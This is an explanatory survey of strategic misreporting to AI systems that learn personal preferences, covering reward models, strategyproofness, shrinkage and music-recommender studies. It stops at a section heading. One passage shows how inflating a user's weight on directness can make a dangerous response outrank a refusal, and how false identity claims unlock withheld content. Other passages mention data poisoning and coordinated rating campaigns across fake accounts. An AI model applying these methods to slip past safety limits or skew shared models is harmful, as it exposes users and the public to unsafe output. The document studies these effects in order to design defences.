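# How users can strategically manipulate AI systems that learn personal preferences

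## How an assistant learns one user's preferences, and what misreporting means

An AI system that learns personal preferences adapts its output to each user based on that user's answers, ratings or past behaviour. Chatbots and music services both do some version of this. Researchers call finding out what a user wants "preference elicitation", and it works best when users answer truthfully. A user who understands how the system uses answers may get a better result by answering untruthfully. For example, the user might exaggerate a taste, claim a false profession to get franker replies, or give a response a low rating only so that other people stop receiving it. A misreport is an answer that differs from the user's true preference and that the user gives to change the outcome.

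Economists have studied misreporting in voting for half a century. Their results apply only partly to AI, because an election produces one winner for everyone, while a personalized assistant can give each user something different.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. Developers then commonly adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see a prompt and two possible responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second program that scores responses to a prompt and gives higher scores to those people tend to pick. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Comparisons are useful because people often cannot explain why they prefer one response but can still choose it.

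To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write as

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are the two responses. The sign ≻ means "preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a person shown x prefers y to y′. On the right, r(x, y) is the reward of response y. The sigmoid function, σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that response's chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%.

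The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. Under this model, an honest user who values y one point above y′ will still pick y′ about 27% of the time, so one unexpected choice doesn't prove that the user lied. Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

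The standard version uses one reward function for everybody. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer displeases 49% of users every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its support displeases everyone about half the time.

### User weights and reward features

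The personalized version splits the reward in two:

reward for user h = w_h · φ(x, y) = w_h1 φ_1(x, y) + w_h2 φ_2(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y)

The φ terms are the reward features, d numerical scores of a response that are the same for every user. The w terms are the user weights, which record how much user h cares about each feature. A weight is negative when the user dislikes the feature.

For example, the features might be brevity and technical detail. Response A scores 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on detail, and response B scores 0.3 and 0.9. A user with a weight of 2 on brevity and 1 on detail gets a reward of 1.8 from A and 1.5 from B, and so leans towards A. With the same scores, a user with weights of 1 and 2 gets 1.2 from A and 2.1 from B, and will pick B about 71% of the time.

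Developers learn the features from comparisons by many raters, with each comparison labelled by rater. For a new user, Barreto and colleagues freeze the features and fit only that user's weights. Fitting the weights takes 10 to 20 questions in a similar system, described in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). In one set-up that Barreto and colleagues tested, the shared model that computes the features had roughly two billion parameters, and each user had 32 weights.

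While the features stay frozen, a new user's answers change only that user's weights. The original raters had more influence because their choices determined what the features measure. If the developer later adds the new user's answers to the training data, those answers also help determine what the features measure.

Learned features also have no names. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that mixing the features together and undoing the mixing in the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. A user who wants to game such a system therefore can't directly adjust a feature labelled "humour", and has to influence it through the responses they choose. However, designers can add their own features, and Barreto and colleagues suggest safety, helpfulness and factuality.

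Researchers still disagree about how much personal weights improve an assistant. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) describes the evidence as mixed: some studies report gains over a common reward model, while another found that the common model often did as well or better. Kang's theorem requires users' weights to vary enough to cover every feature direction that could change which response is best. Users gain little from misreporting their preferences where personal weights barely change the responses.

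### Strategyproofness and its limits

A procedure is strategyproof if no participant can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, for every participant i, every true preference t, every possible lie t′ and every set of reports R from the others,

u_i(f(t, R)) ≥ u_i(f(t′, R))

where f is the procedure that turns reports into an outcome and u_i is participant i's true utility, the value that i places on that outcome. Another name for the property is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. It is a demanding standard, since a single situation in which a single lie pays is enough to break it. In return, participants under a strategyproof procedure need not guess what anybody else will do.

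*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) restates strategyproofness in a form that is easier to check. A participant's menu is the set of outcomes they can bring about by changing only their own report. A procedure is strategyproof exactly when truthful reporting gets each participant their favourite outcome from a menu that their own report cannot enlarge.

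In an ordinary election, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives an example with three voters and three alternatives, a, b and c. Each voter names a favourite, the alternative with the most votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. The first voter names a and the second names b. The third prefers c to b and b to a. If the third voter honestly names c, all three alternatives tie and a wins, which is that voter's worst result. If the third voter names b instead, b wins.

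Redesigning the ballot does not remove the problem. Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) for all significant voting systems that don't involve chance, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that picks one outcome for everyone from at least three alternatives, when participants may hold any preferences. If every alternative can win under some set of votes, the rule is either open to manipulation or dictatorial, meaning that a single fixed participant always gets their favourite, however the others vote.

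The lecture notes *Mechanism Design* prove the two-voter case for a strategyproof rule under which every alternative can win. Under such a rule, an alternative cannot win if both voters prefer another. If voter 1 ranks *a* first and *b* second, and voter 2 ranks *b* first and *a* second, the winner must therefore be *a* or *b*. Suppose it is *a*, and voter 2 then moves *a* to the bottom of their ranking. The winner must still be *a* or *b*, but it cannot be *b*, because voter 2 could then have obtained *b* in the original situation by falsely submitting the second ranking. So *a* wins even though voter 2 ranks it last. Applying the same reasoning to every pair of alternatives shows that one voter always gets their top choice.

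Relaxing any of the theorem's conditions may make a strategyproof rule possible. With only two alternatives, a majority vote is strategyproof. Choosing one voter at random and following that voter's wishes also gives nobody a reason to lie, but it ignores every other vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that a voting rule learned by a neural network remains manipulable in principle if it meets the theorem's conditions. The paper adds that ordinary reward-model training already acts as a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, in which an alternative earns points according to its position on each ballot.

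### Why averages invite exaggeration

For numerical settings, the most relevant way around the problem is to restrict the preferences. Suppose three users must share one setting on one feature, and they want 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. If the system averages honest reports, the result is about 0.47. The third user can raise it to exactly 0.9 by reporting 2.2, since (0.2 + 0.3 + 2.2)/3 = 0.9. In a larger group the lie has to be bigger, but without a cap on reports some number always works. The first user can retaliate by reporting −1.9, which brings the average back down to 0.2, and the third can then report an even higher number.

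Limiting the range of reports reduces how far a user can move the average by misreporting. If reports must be between 0 and 1, the third user's best lie is 1, which moves the average only to 0.5.

Using the median, the middle report when all are in order, removes the motive to misreport. The median is 0.3 under honest reports, and it stays at 0.3 whether the third user reports 0.9, 2.2 or a million. By reporting less than 0.3, the third user could lower the median as far as 0.2, but that is further from 0.9. The third user could produce any number under the average, but can only produce results from 0.2 to 0.3 under the median, and an honest report already gives the result in that range nearest to 0.9.

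Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, argued for the median using the example of juries and committees that must agree on a sum of money. He complained that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", as quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of Karl Pearson's biography of him.

The median's drawback is that it ignores how far away the outlying users are. Suppose each user's loss is the square of the distance between the setting and the one they want. For these three users, honest averaging gives the smallest possible total loss, 0.29. The median gives a modestly higher total, 0.37, but that is much lower than the 0.85 that results once the third user has dragged the average to 0.9.

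The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not forbid this, because each user has one favourite point and likes a setting less the further it lies from that point on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask only for each person's favourite point, treat everyone alike and never choose a point when everyone would prefer another. He found that the strategyproof ones are all medians, sometimes with a few fixed extra ballots added. The extra ballots matter when the number of voters is even, because there is then no single middle ballot. If two users want 0 and 1 and the system takes the midpoint, the user who wants 0 can report −1 and get exactly 0.

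However, a user's weights are a list of numbers, and the median protects less well against misreporting in several dimensions. Taking a separate median for each feature stays strategyproof if what a user wants on one feature does not depend on the setting of another, which is unlikely for features like brevity and detail. An alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) shows that one user among many can bring it closer to their own target by lying, and that no fixed limit on the proportional gain holds in every case. Large gains require a rather precise arrangement of targets, and the gain is very probably limited when there are many users whose reports are independent. But the most effective lies shift reports towards the features on which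 people already disagree most. If everyone lied in that way, the reports would be more polarized than the users' actual preferences.

### What a report can change

With a personalized assistant, much depends on whose results a report affects.

Misreporting preferences may change only the reporter's own results. Suppose a system gives each user the response with the highest reward under the weights that user reports. A user who reports their true weights gets their favourite response, so lying cannot get them a better one. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because users do not share a common outcome, and each user's report determines only their own replies. Real systems, however, estimate the weights from a few answers and often apply shrinkage, pulling the estimate towards zero or the population average when a user has given little data. A user who expects this may have a reason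 to exaggerate.

A report may also change the limits that the system applies to the reporter. Suppose the system treats safety as just another feature, and a dangerous but direct response scores −2 on safety and 1 on directness, while a refusal scores 0 on both. With weights of 1 and 1, the dangerous response gets a total of −1 and ranks below the refusal. If a user raises the weight on directness to 3, the dangerous response gets 1 and ranks above it. A designer can prevent such trades by setting a safety floor, a minimum requirement that no user's weights can override. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement of this sort, in which ethical principles fix the weight of universal values and user feedback settles only the personal trade-offs within those bounds. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, suggests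 combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters out unsafe responses.

Users can't gain anything by lying about limits that are the same for everyone. But when the limits depend on who the user claims to be, such as an adult or a doctor, the claim gives the user access to responses the assistant would otherwise withhold. The procedure then cannot be strategyproof for anyone who wants those responses, so the designer has to check the claim or accept that some people will make it falsely.

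Finally, a report may change the shared model: the reward features, a common reward model or the language model itself. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat alignment as a problem of social choice whenever an AI system's decisions affect more than one person, and they describe self-serving misreports as a harm to the others. Voting theory applies most directly to this case. One rater among many thousands usually has little influence, so people with a common aim have reason to coordinate their ratings across several accounts in a feedback campaign.

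A single thumbs-down might adjust a user's own profile today and enter the training data for everyone's model next year. Honest feedback could then be the user's best strategy for shaping their own profile but a poor one for influencing the shared model.

### Strategic users and attackers

Strategyproofness is a guarantee about people who have real preferences and pursue them. A strategic user lies to get particular results, and so has no reason to lie if honesty gets the best ones. An attacker may want anything, including an assistant that works badly for everyone, and may accept a loss to get it. One common method, which security researchers call data poisoning, is to add training data chosen to make a model learn what the attacker wants.

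El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast malicious participants with strategic ones. Researchers who study malicious participants usually assume that a majority is honest and examine how much damage the rest can do. Those who study strategic behaviour have to allow for the possibility that every participant is misreporting to pull the result towards their own target. A defence can work against one problem and fail against the other. For example, no colluding minority can move the geometric median arbitrarily far, but individual users can still benefit from lying.

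Fake accounts make it less clear what counts as misreporting, because a user can change the result even when every account reports their real preference. In the three-user example, the third user could not raise the median by lying from one account. With two more accounts that also report 0.9, the five reports are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the median is 0.9. The guarantee assumed one report per person, so a system that relies on it also needs some way to detect when several accounts belong to the same person.

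The first cases are reports that mainly change the reporter's own results, followed by claims that loosen safety limits or unlock restricted content. The later cases involve models that many people share. They start with proposals to give users a reason to report honestly and end with systems in which some users' ratings change what everyone else receives.

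## Reward factorization: does honesty pay when the weights are your own?

Honesty is most likely to benefit users when their answers change only their own results. Shenfeld and colleagues' PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization) system comes close to this, because a new user's 10 to 20 answers set only that user's weights.

### How PReF finds a user's weights

Training starts with a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A filled cell records which response the user preferred. Most cells can be empty. In the larger of two datasets, about 3% were filled. Training searches for a few weights per user and a few feature scores per pair that, when multiplied together, reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible.

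Because the weights and features are multiplied together, a search that starts from random numbers can get stuck on a poor combination. Shenfeld and colleagues start instead from a singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table with a few underlying patterns, and then refine the weights and features together. A neural network learns to compute the features from the text, so the system can later score responses that nobody has rated. The researchers used eight features on one dataset and six on the other, where adding more helped little.

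For a new user, only the weights are unknown. After each answer, PReF chooses the weights w that minimize

−Σ log P(answer s | w) + (β/2)(w_1² + … + w_d²)

The sum runs over all the user's answers so far and is small when the weights make those answers probable under the Bradley–Terry model. The second term penalizes large weights, and β sets its strength. Statisticians call this regularized logistic regression. Without the penalty, a user who picked the shorter response every time could end up with an infinite weight on brevity. The penalty keeps the weights finite but also shrinks them toward zero.

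PReF also chooses its questions based on the user's earlier answers. A range of weights is still plausible given those answers, so PReF next asks the user to compare the two responses for which the predicted strength of preference varies most across that range. After several questions about length, for example, the next pair will probably differ in something else, such as formality. In a test on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

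Once the system has the weights, it adapts the output without retraining the language model. One method steers the text towards higher reward as the model generates it. Another method prepares a large pool of responses in different styles and shows the one that scores highest under the user's weights. The researchers used this second method with OpenAI's GPT-4o because they could not modify that model.

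### What a few answers can establish

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 set the volunteer's weights, and in the other 15 the volunteer chose between a personalized response and GPT-4o's default one. Volunteers chose the personalized response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%). Some volunteers chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

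The volunteers did not know that their early answers would shape the later responses, so they had no reason to misreport. The experiment therefore measures how well PReF works with honest users. The features came from 84 simulated users, which makes the result more impressive, but the sample was small and unusual.

In simulations, PReF's responses beat the unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after 5 answers and 85% after 20. Another test used instructions that real people had written for a chatbot. Responses that followed these instructions beat the default 61.9% of the time, while PReF reached 76.7% with five answers from a simulated version of each person. Comparisons may thus convey some preferences better than a direct description.

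However, good answers from the new user cannot make up for poor features. Barreto and colleagues, whose model has the same structure, prove a bound on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. This bound approaches zero only as the number of raters grows, no matter how many comparisons each rater supplies. For a given number of comparisons, it is lowest when each comes from a different rater. A user whose tastes none of the raters shared may therefore get poor responses even if they answer honestly.

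After only a few answers, the weights are also still very uncertain. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this uncertainty in *The Missing Coefficients* for a method they call Bayesian Pairwise Merging. The method starts from a library of models, each trained to do well on one quality, and blends them in proportion to the user's weights. Before the user answers anything, it gives every quality the same expected weight. Each comparison then makes some weights more plausible and others less so, and the blend uses the average of the plausible weights.

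In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25, nearly as often as they should. But intervals based on no answers were about as wide, so 25 comparisons had hardly narrowed down the weights. Still, 10 comparisons were enough to produce blends that simulated users preferred to an equal mixture. An assistant can improve its responses well before it knows a user's weights precisely, and until then the developer's starting assumptions strongly influence what the user gets.

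### The argument for honesty

Suppose that the system has a fixed set of responses to choose from, that a user's answers affect nobody else, and that honest answers reveal the user's weights exactly. Let w be the true weights and r the weights that the user's answers imply. The system shows the response y(r) with the highest value of r · φ(y). If the user is honest, r equals w, and so for every possible lie r′

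w · φ(y(w)) ≥ w · φ(y(r′))

The left side is the highest true reward of any response in the set, and a lie can only lead to another response in the same set. This proves that honesty is optimal under these conditions. In the terms of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, each user is a dictator over only their own responses.

The GPT-4o experiment roughly fits these conditions, because the volunteers' answers did not affect which responses were in the pool. The argument requires a fixed set of permitted responses, and the set is not fixed if a user's weights can loosen safety limits. The argument also takes the shared features as given, although coordinated raters might have distorted them.

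The condition that fails most often is exact knowledge of the weights. Honesty may not be the user's best strategy even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a user is sure they prefer response A to response B, and values it 0.5 more. The system's estimate is 1 above or 1 below the reported difference, with equal probability. If the user reports honestly, the estimate is 1.5 or −0.5, so they get the wrong response half the time. If they overstate the difference as 2, the estimate is 3 or 1, and they always get A.

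*The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) describes a similar effect. In its model, a user reports one yes-or-no characteristic, and a system that aims only to serve the user predicts their ideal setting from other people's data. If the system has more data on people without the characteristic, a user who has it may do better by denying it, because the prediction is then less noisy, though biased.

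### Why shrinkage rewards exaggeration

Shrinkage gives users a more direct reason to misreport. In a simplified example that leaves out most of PReF, a system asks a user ten times how much they care about detail, and the user answers with a number each time. The system picks the weight that minimizes the sum of squared differences from the ten reports, plus 5 times the square of the weight. That weight is the sum of the reports divided by 15.

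A user with a true weight of 0.8 who reports it honestly gets an estimate of 8/15, or about 0.53. If the user reports 1.2 each time, the estimate is 12/15, or exactly 0.8. The developer applies the penalty to reduce errors for users the system knows little about, but this user knows their own weight and can undo the penalty. The user has less reason to exaggerate as data accumulates. With a hundred reports and the same penalty, an honest user gets 0.76 and would need to report only 0.84 to get 0.8.

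PReF's users cannot report a weight of 1.2, because each answer is only A or B. They can exaggerate by choosing the more detailed response even when they slightly prefer the other one. Suppose that in each of ten questions one response scores a point higher on detail and the two are otherwise the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user with a weight of 0.8 chooses the more detailed response about seven times. With the penalty β set to 1 in PReF's formula, seven such choices give an estimated weight of 0.58. Changing one of the other three answers raises the estimate to 0.90, which is closer to the true weight, but changing all three raises it to 1.63, well above it. With no penalty, seven choices out of ten give 0.85, and the user has little to correct.

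Whether this shrinkage matters depends on how the system uses the weights. If it picks from a fixed pool, as in the GPT-4o experiment, multiplying all of a user's weights by two-thirds leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so exaggerating gains nothing. The ranking can change if some weights shrink more than others. For example, a user might have true weights of 0.6 for brevity and 1 for detail. With the same penalty of 5, ten honest reports about brevity and two about detail give estimates of 0.40 and 0.29, which are in the wrong order. The user can restore the order by reporting 2 for detail both times, which raises that estimate to 0.57. PReF reduces this problem by favouring questions about whatever the earlier answers have covered least.

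In Bayesian Pairwise Merging, shrinkage does affect the output, because it moves every user's weights towards the same equal blend of models. Shen and colleagues compared their method with maximum likelihood, which fits the same choice model without any starting assumption about the weights. After 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred the Bayesian method's output in only 28.4% of the decided contests on summaries of radiology reports, 44.7% on image captions and 43.4% on stories, although its weights varied less from one sample of answers to another. The two methods differ in other ways too, so shrinkage may not account for the whole gap. The experiment shows that users had something to gain from stronger weights, but it doesn't show that they could have gained it by lying, because none of the simulated users exaggerated.

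The closest formal result concerns systems that drop weak influences. In *On incentive-compatible estimators*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2022) extend their earlier model to users with several yes-or-no characteristics. Suppose three characteristics change a user's ideal setting by 1.1, −0.9 and −0.9, and the system ignores any effect smaller than 1. It keeps only the first characteristic and treats everyone as average on the other two. If half of all people have each characteristic, a user with none of the three gets a setting that is 0.9 too low. Falsely claiming the first characteristic raises the setting by 1.1, which leaves it only 0.2 too high.

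Eliaz and Spiegler prove that a procedure that drops variables in this way always gives some users a reason to lie, depending on what they believe about the effects. They also find that honesty is optimal in their model under ridge regression, which shrinks estimates without dropping any. PReF uses a ridge-type penalty, but their finding doesn't contradict the example with ten reports, because users in their model can only affirm or deny a characteristic. A user who can report any number, or answer many comparisons about the same feature, can exaggerate by degrees.

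Exaggeration of this kind need not harm anyone. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) studies settings in which users also want accurate predictions, and finds that strategic behaviour can then improve results for both the users and the system. But exaggeration can hurt honest users if the developer notices it and corrects for it. If most users multiply their reports by 1.5 and the developer responds by dividing every estimate by 1.5, the estimate for the honest user with a weight of 0.8 drops from 0.53 to 0.36. Other users' exaggeration then puts honest users at a greater disadvantage, even though no user's answers directly enter anyone else's profile.

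### When one answer changes the guesses about others

A system that asks few questions can guess a user's other preferences because preferences tend to go together. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built Pep, a system for users about whom the assistant has no earlier data. Each task involved 20 to 30 possible preferences, though a typical user cared about only two to four. Pep learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences occur together. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts their whole profile.

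Pep scored between 77 and 87 in four subject areas, on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. A method that asks no questions and assumes everyone has average preferences scored between 72 and 82. Typical users thus get most of the benefit before they answer anything, while unusual users depend more on their few answers.

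Those unusual users can have a reason to lie. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) assumes honest answers, but its model is simple enough to show this. A user has n preferences, each either 0 or 1. Half of users start with all zeros and half with all ones, and each preference then flips with probability p. The system asks about k of the preferences, copies the answers into its output and guesses the rest. The user's utility is n − k minus the number of preferences the output gets wrong.

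Suppose a system learns ten preferences by asking about only one, and a user has a 1 on that preference and a 0 on the other nine. If the user answers honestly, the system outputs all ones, which is wrong on the other nine, and the user's utility is 0. If the user lies and answers 0, the system outputs all zeros, which is wrong only on the preference it asked about, and the utility is 8. These are the only two outputs the user can get. Because lying produces the better one, the system is not strategyproof, even though the user's answer affects nobody else.

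When p is 0.1, about one user in ten would do better by lying. Asking a single question still gives users the highest average utility at these values, so this incentive doesn't mean the system is badly designed. The incentive is calculated from the model, and neither Park and colleagues nor Bose and colleagues tested whether people respond to it.

To lie successfully, a user has to know which preferences the system treats as related. Park and colleagues assume that users do not know this. In one of their examples, a traveller planning a trip to an unfamiliar city can say which of two places she would prefer, but does not know which general type of visitor she is. Someone who uses an assistant regularly could learn which preferences it links, for instance by noticing that a request for formal wording also makes the answers longer.

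Asking more questions leaves the system less to guess, so users gain less by lying, but it takes up their time. Park and colleagues measured this trade-off on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. When each question subtracted 0.3 of the value of a correct guess, average utility was highest at four questions. When they gave much more importance to the worst-served users, the best number rose to nine or ten. In a chat, it may be simpler to let users state exceptions. The user in the example above could say "1 here, but 0 on everything else" and have no reason to lie.

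### Answering now to change the next question

An early answer can also affect which questions come later. When two simulated users gave different answers to the same question, Pep's next question differed in 39% to 62% of cases. In one example, the task was to explain why someone might walk to work instead of driving. A user who liked a conversational tone was next asked about humour, while a user who disliked it was asked about formal definitions and never about humour. Someone who dislikes a chatty tone but enjoys jokes might therefore claim to like the tone to get the question about humour. Whether this helps them depends on how much chattier the final response becomes.

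Economists know this problem from laboratory experiments. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, analyse experiments that adapt their questions to a participant's earlier choices and pay out on one of those choices. Suppose an experimenter offers a participant a choice between a lottery ticket and a small sum of money, and raises the sum until the participant takes it. A participant who knows the offers stop at that point will hold out for more than the ticket is worth to them.

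Another of their examples involves two rounds of bets on which of two events will happen. After the first round, the experimenter doubles the relative price of betting on whichever event the participant backed. A participant who thinks the second event has a 70% chance, and who is paid for one round chosen at random, earns 0.61 on average by betting honestly in both rounds. Backing the less likely event first, to get a better price on the more likely one in the second round, earns 0.68 on average.

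Echenique and Prasad prove that better designs can remove or limit this incentive. In the lottery experiment, making the payment depend only on the participant's final decision is enough. The experimenter can then halve the range of possible answers with each question, and the participant has no reason to lie. They also give a procedure for learning how probable a participant thinks various events are. It keeps the possible gain from lying below any chosen level and needs only slightly more questions than fast methods that ignore the incentive to lie.

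These proofs do not apply directly to PReF, because a PReF user benefits only from the final weights, not from the questions themselves. A user willing to lie can usually influence those weights by answering the later questions falsely, without first steering which questions the system asks. Steering matters more when the system asks so few questions that it may never ask about something the user cares about. A user can then gain from a false early answer even if every later answer is honest.

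The tests of PReF and Pep included no users who tried any of this. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes that earlier work on learning from preferences has largely assumed truthful reports, and calls the effect of strategic reports an important open challenge. To find evidence of what users actually do, researchers have had to study systems that people use every day, such as music services.

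## Music listeners who steer recommendations, alone and together

Music services learn from the songs that people like, skip and replay. A listener who knows this may click to react to the current song or to influence which songs come next. These motives are hard to tell apart on a real service, because each click changes the later songs, and those songs affect later clicks. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building a music player in which clicks had no effect on the songs played.

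### An experiment with a music player

The player picked songs at random from 196 popular ones in 16 genres. Participants could like, dislike, skip or restart each song, but nothing they did affected which songs came next. The researchers varied only what they told participants.

The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Everyone then listened for five minutes, with instructions to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song, and told the rest nothing new. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657,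 after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

Participants told about likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. The group told nothing new fell about halfway between. Participants told about listening time varied it more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

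Expecting personal recommendations also changed participants' behaviour. Those who expected them liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and clicked elsewhere on the player 6.9 more times. They spent less time on each song, so they may have given up some enjoyment to provide more feedback. The effect on likes and dislikes was larger for people who used music services more than once a week (4.7 extra) than for the others (1.5 extra).

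One objection is that participants may have been trying to please the researchers, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone told that the algorithm counts likes may click "like" just to be helpful. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions never mentioned those buttons. They also point out that each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so could not easily guess what the researchers were comparing. This makes a demand effect unlikely to explain the whole result, but people who expected recommendations may simply have found the task more interesting.

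The researchers found no clear sign that participants who expected recommendations responded more strongly to information about how the algorithm worked, as they should have if they were planning ahead. The researchers suggest this is because participants already believed, from experience with other services, that likes matter most.

Clicking more often is also different from misreporting, since a listener who clicks "like" on a song they enjoy is telling the truth. The experiment shows that people adjust how much they reveal, and in what form, based on what they believe about the algorithm. The evidence that some of them give false answers comes from what they said afterwards.

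### What listeners say they do

After the listening sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described strategizing on the platforms they normally use, 28% did not, and 25% gave ambiguous answers. One participant misreported in the strict sense during the study, giving a thumbs-up to a song they disliked in order to get more punk music: "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that the service would not play too many similar ones. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts.

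These percentages are rough. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions, and the 47% figure has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategizing, which may have prompted some people to say yes. Real services seldom explain their algorithms as the researchers did, so listeners have to guess what works. Cen and colleagues did not test whether strategizing gets people better music.

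A smaller survey in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) had a similar result. Of 100 Americans asked about TikTok, nearly 60% said they took steps to shape their feeds. One respondent watched videos in the "correct" category to the end even when they were not interesting, and skipped videos in the "wrong" categories. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users.

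### Hiding tastes from a helpful platform

Haupt and colleagues also built a model of why people do this. In the model, the platform's goals are identical to its users' goals, so users have no reason to distrust it. The platform shows each new user random videos for a trial period, counts which kinds they watch, and then picks one kind to recommend.

The main example has three kinds of video: majority-preferred, mainstream and minority-preferred. Suppose minority users like 90% of mainstream videos, 90% of minority-preferred videos and no majority-preferred videos. The platform recommends minority-preferred videos to anyone who watched at least one of them or watched nothing. It recommends majority-preferred videos to everyone else.

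During the short trial period, a minority user who watches exactly what they like watches an average of 0.3 mainstream and 0.3 minority-preferred videos. This user has a 19% chance of watching something mainstream but nothing minority-preferred, in which case the platform mistakes them for a majority user. Skipping every mainstream video reduces that chance to zero.

If each enjoyable video in the trial is worth 1 and the right recommendations afterwards are worth 1.8, the honest user expects 0.6 + 0.81 × 1.8, or about 2.05. The user who skips mainstream videos expects 0.3 + 1.8, or 2.10. Hiding a real taste therefore leaves the user slightly better off, even though the platform is trying to help. In the solution Haupt and colleagues describe, minority users also watch minority-preferred videos they dislike. Under this rule, that gains them nothing, because skipping the mainstream videos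 already guarantees them the right recommendations.

Each of these users wants only to improve their own feed, but the platform learns minority tastes from all of them together. If most of them skip mainstream videos, the platform infers that minority users dislike such videos. A minority user who honestly watches one then looks like a majority user. Haupt and colleagues prove that, in a population with two types of user, each member of a group that distorts its viewing would do at least as well if the rest of the group watched honestly.

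The platform can reduce the incentive by promising to ignore mainstream viewing, so that minority users can watch what they like without risk. This leaves it with slightly less information. It can also give minority tastes extra weight, though this misclassifies more majority users, or choose trial videos that distinguish the groups better. Explicit feedback helps too, because a user who can press a button to see less of something doesn't have to give up a video they enjoy.

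### Steering as self-correction

The users in that model watch what they like unless they have a strategic reason not to, but real people also get drawn into things they would rather avoid. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to start something and whose impulsive side determines how long they continue.

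In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The music service tries to maximize listening time, so when one of the singer's songs starts and the person keeps listening, the service treats this as a success. The person has to refuse songs they would enjoy in order to get calm music.

Suppose a calm song is worth 1 to this listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 0.8. Other users' habits make the service suggest the singer by default, and the listener values each step at γ times the step before, where γ is less than 1. Always accepting the singer is worth 0.8/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting calm music from then on is worth γ/(1 − γ), so refusing pays only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to be longer than

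r_calm / (r_calm − r_singer) = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps

The smaller the difference between the two rewards, the further ahead the listener has to look. A listener who doesn't look far enough ahead keeps accepting the singer's songs, and the service achieves its goal.

A button that signals disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If the singer's songs hold the listener's attention twice as long as calm ones, and the nuisance of pressing the button is set at 0.1, the button shortens the required horizon from 5 steps to 3.5 under Shirali's formula. The listener can then signal disinterest without refusing all of the singer's songs.

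Refusing an enjoyable song in this case gives the service a more accurate picture of what the listener wants on reflection, even though it looks like a misreport. A platform that discounted such refusals as strategic would discard its best evidence. Shirali's result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the service knows how each type of user behaves.

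### One song in a few hundred playlists

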